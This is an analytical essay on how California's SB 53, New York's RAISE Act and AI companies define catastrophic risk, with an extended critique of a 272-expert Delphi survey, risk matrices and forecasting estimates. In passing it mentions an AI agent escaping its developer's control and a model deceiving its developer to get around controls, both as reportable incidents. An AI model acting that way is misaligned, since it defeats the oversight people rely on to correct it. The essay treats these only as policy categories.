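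SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for two other kinds of event. If someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, or a developer loses control of a model, a single resulting injury makes the event a critical safety incident that the developer must report. New York state senators adopted the same rule. A developer would therefore have to report an AI agent that escaped its control and broke one person's arm, but not necessarily a chatbot that helped a gunman kill eight people. The lower threshold makes sense for loss of control because a small failure may come before a large one, but the same could be true of failed safeguards against violent users.

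### How likely is too likely

Nearly all these definitions give a number for severity but describe likelihood only in words. In the two state laws, the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer must decide what that means when it assesses a model. A hypothetical chemical attack that would kill 60 people, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, has an expected toll of 0.006 deaths a year. If a model were nearly certain to contribute to five separate shootings a year, each killing eight people, the expected toll would be about 40. Only the chemical attack could be catastrophic under SB 53, and that depends on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material".

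Companies have to consider how likely a harm is, but they rarely set a limit on that likelihood. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of CBRN harm. It uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It gives no maximum probability when it explains how it accepts the remaining risk, so an outsider who disagreed with a model's release could not point to a number that OpenAI had exceeded.

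In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they are keeping risks below acceptable limits. Their example limit for AI-enabled biological weapons was 1 in 100,000.

Such a limit would be much stricter than anything in the state laws, but what it permits depends on how a regulator applies it. If it applied to each model's yearly risk, and 20 models each carried an independent risk exactly at the limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 5,000 a year. A single probability for all biological attacks would also treat attacks with very different death tolls the same. At 1 in 100,000 a year, an attack that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, while one that would kill 60 has an expected toll of 0.0006.

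Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants sometimes lower the permitted probability of an accident as the possible number of deaths rises. A similar rule for AI might allow, as an illustration, a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an incident with at least 10 deaths, but only a 1 in a million chance of one with at least 100,000. This would avoid a sharp cutoff at 50 deaths and give companies a reason to consider smaller attacks without treating them like pandemics.

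Nobody can reliably estimate a risk of 1 in 100,000 from evidence like the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which could not establish whether AI helped or hindered them on the core tasks. The number of people who want to carry out a biological attack is also unknown. A company could therefore satisfy the limit by choosing convenient assumptions. But a company that writes down a number has to state its assumptions, and critics can then challenge them one at a time, which is much easier than challenging a holistic judgment.

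So far, companies have mostly avoided such numbers. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and gave them overall scores of 8 to 35 per cent. Almost all of the frameworks lacked quantitative risk tolerances. Some of them, including Anthropic's, have changed since then.

### Why set the threshold high?

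OpenAI says in a footnote that it set a high threshold to make sure the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many less severe harms. This is a good argument if attention is scarce, because a team that has to investigate every assault in which someone used a chatbot may have little time left to study whether the next model could help start an epidemic.

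A threshold that triggers a drastic response has to be high, or companies will find reasons not to apply it. The *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level in biology until it has suitable safeguards. It would be absurd to stop development because a model might contribute to one poisoning, since search engines and pharmacies might too.

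Supporters of high thresholds can also argue that ordinary law covers smaller crimes. The South Korean court sentenced the woman who drugged the drinks to life in prison under ordinary criminal law. In the United States, victims' families are suing OpenAI under existing law. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it preserves every duty and remedy under other laws.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Criminal law mainly deals with the attacker, and in three of the five cases the attacker died. Punishing a poisoner may not give the company any reason to change its chatbot. Civil suits can put pressure on companies, but they are slow, and OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. If the courts agree with OpenAI, ordinary law will not fill the gap for this kind of harm.

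### What a high threshold leaves out

The simplest objection is that small harms add up. Twenty attacks with eight deaths each would kill 160 people, more than three times the threshold in SB 53, but no single attack would meet it. Treating the attacks separately would be fair if they were unrelated, but they might share a cause, such as an update that made one popular chatbot worse at recognising violent users. The law does not define "incident", so someone could argue that the update was a single incident that resulted in all the attacks, though most readers would probably take "incident" to mean one attack.

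A second problem is that warnings go unrecorded. California's critical safety incidents generally involve actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which can count even if nobody is hurt. No similar exception covers a human attacker whom police arrest in time. It is also unclear whether a developer must report a CBRN attack that kills fewer people than it could have. If someone releases a nerve agent that might have killed 200 people and it kills three, a developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never "materialized", because fewer than 50 people were harmed. That would be a poor reason not to report an attack that used the developer's model.

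California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and New York must begin a year later. Because of this gap, neither series is likely to include shootings or ordinary poisonings in which the attacker used a chatbot. Legislators will therefore have little official information about incidents below the threshold of 50 when they consider whether it was the right number. California's Department of Technology must also review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but this review doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

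More reporting would require companies to decide when a conversation had contributed to a death, which even courts find difficult. Officials could also receive many reports about chatbots that made no difference. The EU has accepted some of this burden by sometimes requiring a report after a single death.

A legislature could set a high threshold for when a company must hold back a model and a low one for what it must report. California already uses a low reporting threshold for stolen models and loss of control. If it had also used one for deaths in which a chatbot gave practical help, OpenAI might have had to report what it knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations within 15 days of discovering the connection, without having to treat every question about guns as a possible catastrophe.

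## How 272 experts weighed severity against likelihood

Most laws and company policies define a catastrophe by a number of deaths but describe its likelihood only in words. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts for numbers on both. The experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave an average estimate of 21 per cent for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of this kind by 2030, but the survey's definition of a catastrophe included events that killed no one.

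### Who answered and what they rated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The results came out as a working paper on 3 June 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

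The experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Many are also among the paper's nearly 200 authors, but a core team of five designed the study and analysed the answers.

The 24 risks were the subdomains of the MIT repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panel for weapons and cyberattacks had 84 people and the one for false information had 71. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows four.

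| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local outage | At most slight irregularities |
| 2, minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to a city-wide power cut | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
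| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse |

The other six are property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would be a level 3 harm by its death toll. So would a nerve-agent attack that killed 60 people, although California's law could treat the same attack as catastrophic. Level 4 covers death tolls up to and including one million.

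The experts did this twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. They generally considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and governments and the developers of general-purpose models the most responsible.

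### Weapons and cyberattacks compared with false information

Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems have abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, conflicting goals or malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
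|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks almost the same mean severity as false information, but about 1.6 times the chance of catastrophe. The intervals around those two chances overlap slightly. The intervals show how much the average might have varied with a different group of similar experts. Experts can agree closely and still be wrong, so the intervals don't measure how close the average is to the truth.

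Pragmatic mitigations cut the figure for weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, one of the largest falls in the survey. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the experts may have thought this risk easier to reduce, they may have known of measures already under way, or the figure may have fallen further because it started higher. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

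These figures cover a category that includes cyberattacks and many other weapons as well as explosives and poisons, so none of them is an estimate for explosives or poisons alone. Saeri and colleagues note that the category ranges from state weapons programmes to lone attackers with off-the-shelf AI tools. An expert worried only about power grids and an expert worried only about nerve agents could both have answered 21 per cent. Adding the figure for dangerous capabilities would not help, because the two categories overlap.

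Saeri and colleagues say that splitting the categories further would have overburdened the experts, who already had 24 risks to consider. That is a fair reason, but it means we can learn little from the survey about the kinds of weapons in the criminal cases. A homemade bomb or a drugged drink would normally cause level 3 harm at most, and the published figures for this category don't separate levels 3 and 4.

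### How two risks can share a mean

Mean severity is a weighted average of the five levels. If *p*₁ is the probability of level 1, *p*₂ the probability of level 2, and so on, then:

mean severity = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

Very different sets of probabilities can give the same result. Here are two invented risks.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean severity |
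|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 3.5 |

Risk A will almost certainly do substantial harm and has a modest chance of being catastrophic. Risk B has a one in four chance of doing little or no harm, but it is three times as likely as A to be catastrophic. The mean doesn't show this difference because B's milder outcomes offset its worse ones.

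The mean also treats the levels as evenly spaced. The step from level 3 to level 4 counts as much as the step from level 4 to level 5, but in deaths the steps are enormous and unequal. If a typical level 3 harm kills 10 people, a level 4 harm kills 10,000 and a level 5 harm kills 2 million, the expected toll is about 203,000 deaths for A and 602,500 for B. Almost all of these deaths come from level 5 in both cases, so anyone who cares mainly about deaths should look at the chance of catastrophe and largely ignore the mean.

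The survey's results show a milder version of this pattern. If we recalculate without the catastrophic outcomes, the mean is about 3.09 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.21 for false information. The experts apparently expected false information to do slightly more harm under ordinary circumstances, but weapons and cyberattacks to be worse if things went very badly.

### Ten deaths or a million

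A small attack with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10 people has an expected toll of one death. So does a pandemic with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 1,000,000 people, which makes the two equally bad by expected value.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, uses expected value to assess what would happen if AI let many more science graduates make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks with them. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

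Although the small attack and the pandemic have the same expected death toll, one reason to give the pandemic more weight is that a million deaths could overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that scattered small attacks wouldn't. But the pandemic's probability is harder to check than that of a common kind of attack, which analysts can compare with past cases. If the estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 is wrong by a factor of 100, the pandemic's expected toll could be 100 deaths or a hundredth of a death.

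A threshold doesn't address this problem because it depends only on severity. Under a threshold of more than 50 deaths, like California's, the pandemic qualifies but the small attack does not, however likely it becomes. Neither qualifies under the survey's threshold, because the pandemic falls one death short of level 5.

Many organisations use a coloured risk matrix instead, and the EU's Code of Practice allows companies to do so. The matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, with each cell coloured by priority. Suppose a company scores both from 1 to 5. It takes its severity scores from the survey's levels, and gives a likelihood score of 1 to anything rarer than 1 in 10,000 and a score of 4 to anything between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5. It then multiplies the two scores and colours results up to 4 green, results from 5 to 14 amber, and anything higher red.

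| Method | Small attack | Pandemic | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Threshold of more than 50 deaths | Below | Above | Pandemic |
| Threshold of more than 1 million deaths | Below | Just below | Neither |
| Coloured matrix | 4 × 3 = 12, amber | 1 × 4 = 4, green | Small attack |

The company could reverse the last result by colouring every cell in the top two severity columns red, even though the two risks would be unchanged.

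### What is wrong with risk matrices

Cox's mathematical analysis of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found four main faults. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent), because very different risks end up in the same cell. It can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Its categories are a poor guide to dividing a budget. The ratings also depend on subjective judgements, so two people can rate the same risks in opposite ways.

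The company's matrix has the first two faults. Suppose the pandemic's probability rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 20,000. Its expected toll is now 50 deaths, but the pandemic is still in the rarest band and still green. The small attack has an expected toll of one death and is still amber. A manager who dealt with amber risks first would put the smaller risk ahead of one 50 times as large.

According to Cox, matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events are rarer. If a company's whole list consisted of pairs like this small attack and this more likely pandemic, the matrix would rank every pair wrongly, while a coin toss would get half of them right. This is a serious problem for anyone assessing attacks, because attacks with knives and small bombs are common and epidemics started on purpose are extremely rare.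 A matrix wouldn't necessarily be wrong about every pair of weapons, since that depends on where the company draws its boundaries.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices as a way to promote discussion, keep a workshop on track and direct managers to the highest priorities. Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them. According to an article on risk management in JPT, an oil-industry magazine, some of the flaws can be corrected while others seem harder to fix. A matrix is probably harmless in a first conversation about which risks a company has overlooked, but it is a bad basis for deciding that a model is safe to release. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind each one.

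Saeri and colleagues avoided one of these faults in the Delphi survey. They asked for a spread of probabilities because a single rating would have hidden the experts' uncertainty. But each level still includes very different outcomes. Level 4 presumably covers 100 to a million deaths, so an expert who expected a large bombing and one who expected an epidemic could both have put their points there.

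### A catastrophe without deaths

The survey's levels are also hard to compare across kinds of harm. Level 5 starts at either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. The GovAI report equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, the survey's threshold for deaths is about 80 times as high as its threshold for money. An expert could therefore have given weapons and cyberattacks a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anything close to a million deaths.

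At least one expert seems to have reasoned this way. In a written comment on this category, the expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, and called $20 billion a year the catastrophic level. That figure isn't on the scale, so the expert presumably divided $100 billion by the survey's five years. On that reading, thousands of ordinary attacks can add up to one catastrophe, whereas California and New York count only the damage from a single incident.

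An expert who believes the threshold has already been crossed should put nearly all their points on level 5. If 10 of the 84 experts did that, they would account for about 12 of the 21 percentage points. The published results don't show how many did, or how much of the 21 per cent came from money, deaths or anything else.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the anchors may not be equivalent, and that "authoritarian lock-in" may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say they needed a common scale for such different harms and used the best one they could find, adapted from CSET's framework and another set of severity scales. They tested it on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled in the survey. The tests led them to raise the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion, because some risks already did more damage than that every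 year.

This change left a gap between levels 4 and 5. A loss of $50 billion fits neither, and one expert asked which level to choose in that case. Saeri and colleagues decided that a sixth level would make the survey harder to complete without making it much more precise. They may be right, but a separate question about deaths would have made the results far more useful for comparing weapons.

It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI itself. When Slattery (2026), one of the paper's authors, presented the results in the forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes, not only AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI may only have become associated with the risks because people now use it for nearly everything, without having increased them. One of the survey's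 experts had raised a similar point about biased AI decisions, asking whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. This is again the question of uplift, since a cyberattack in which a state used AI could count fully towards the 21 per cent even if the state would have carried it out anyway.

### What the experts' averages can support

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of expert belief, not as measured frequencies. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached the 10 per cent line, but the researchers call that line a reference level for comparison, not an objective threshold.

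The 18 risks should not be combined into one probability because they are not independent. A single disaster could belong to several categories, and the same race between developers could make many of the risks worse. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the combined probability and expect catastrophes to be correlated.

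An average can also misrepresent a divided panel. If nine experts say 1 per cent and one says 91 per cent, the mean is 10 per cent, which none of them believes, while the median, or middle answer, is 1 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were, so the averages may misrepresent their views to some degree.

The choice of experts could also have pushed the numbers up. Of the 826 people invited, 163 took part, and others nominated themselves through a public form. People who are worried about AI probably had more reason to reply. The experts also rated only their own subjects, and someone who has spent years studying cyberattacks may take them more seriously than other people do. Saeri and colleagues reply that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they accept that these experts may be less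 well calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

All 272 experts were asked to pick, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most, which partly avoids the problem of separate panels. More experts picked weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) than any other risk, which suggests that its high position doesn't depend entirely on the scoring. But that is about 73 people, fewer than the 84 who claimed expertise in the subject, so the result could still come mostly from specialists. Some other risks ranked very differently by concern and by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, was eighth among the experts' concerns and twentieth by severity.

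### Lower forecasts for larger catastrophes

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered at least 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) and a similar number of subject experts. Hadshar, who co-wrote a summary of the AI results, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, while the median AI expert gave 0.35 per cent.

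The tournament's definition of catastrophe was far stricter. More than 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, had to die within five years, compared with one million people in the survey. A financial loss didn't count in the tournament. Saeri and colleagues give this difference in definitions as their main reply to the comparison.

A rough calculation supports them. If a disaster 800 times as deadly is 800 times less likely, a 21 per cent chance of a million deaths corresponds to a 0.026 per cent chance of 800 million, which lies between the two medians from the tournament. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the 21 per cent includes purely financial catastrophes, but the two sets of numbers could be consistent.

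Saeri and colleagues also argue that their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. This comparison supports their results less than it seems to, because the question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, while their own threshold for deaths is one million. Even if the probabilities were similar, their panel would be much more pessimistic about deaths than the forecasters.

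The definitions can't explain all the disagreement, because the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question and their estimates differed by a factor of 35. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split in a smaller project, where the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

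The participants' track records don't show which side to believe. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its participants badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened on four tests of AI ability. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. That is a reason to distrust the lowest forecasts, but across all the questions with known answers the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who predicted the near future well were about as worried about the long run as those who predicted it badly.

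Forecasts about disease outbreaks are a better comparison for the weapons figure, because they cover a smaller catastrophe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely it was that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, which fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory trial. Here too the answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

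A yearly chance of 0.3 per cent adds up to about 1.5 per cent over five years. If these forecasters are right, outbreaks of that size can explain only a small part of the survey's 21 per cent. The rest would have to come from cyberattacks, other weapons or smaller outbreaks, or from the survey's panel being more pessimistic.

Forecasts can also depend heavily on assumptions about what AI can do. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The panel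 that Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still started from 0.3 per cent. The two panels had different members, but the comparison suggests that people may not raise their estimates as much as they predict they will.

The earlier study also named specific safeguards, whereas Saeri and colleagues left each expert to imagine the "pragmatic mitigations" because they feared that details would influence the answers. In the earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The reduction was about two-thirds, compared with 43 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks in the Delphi survey.
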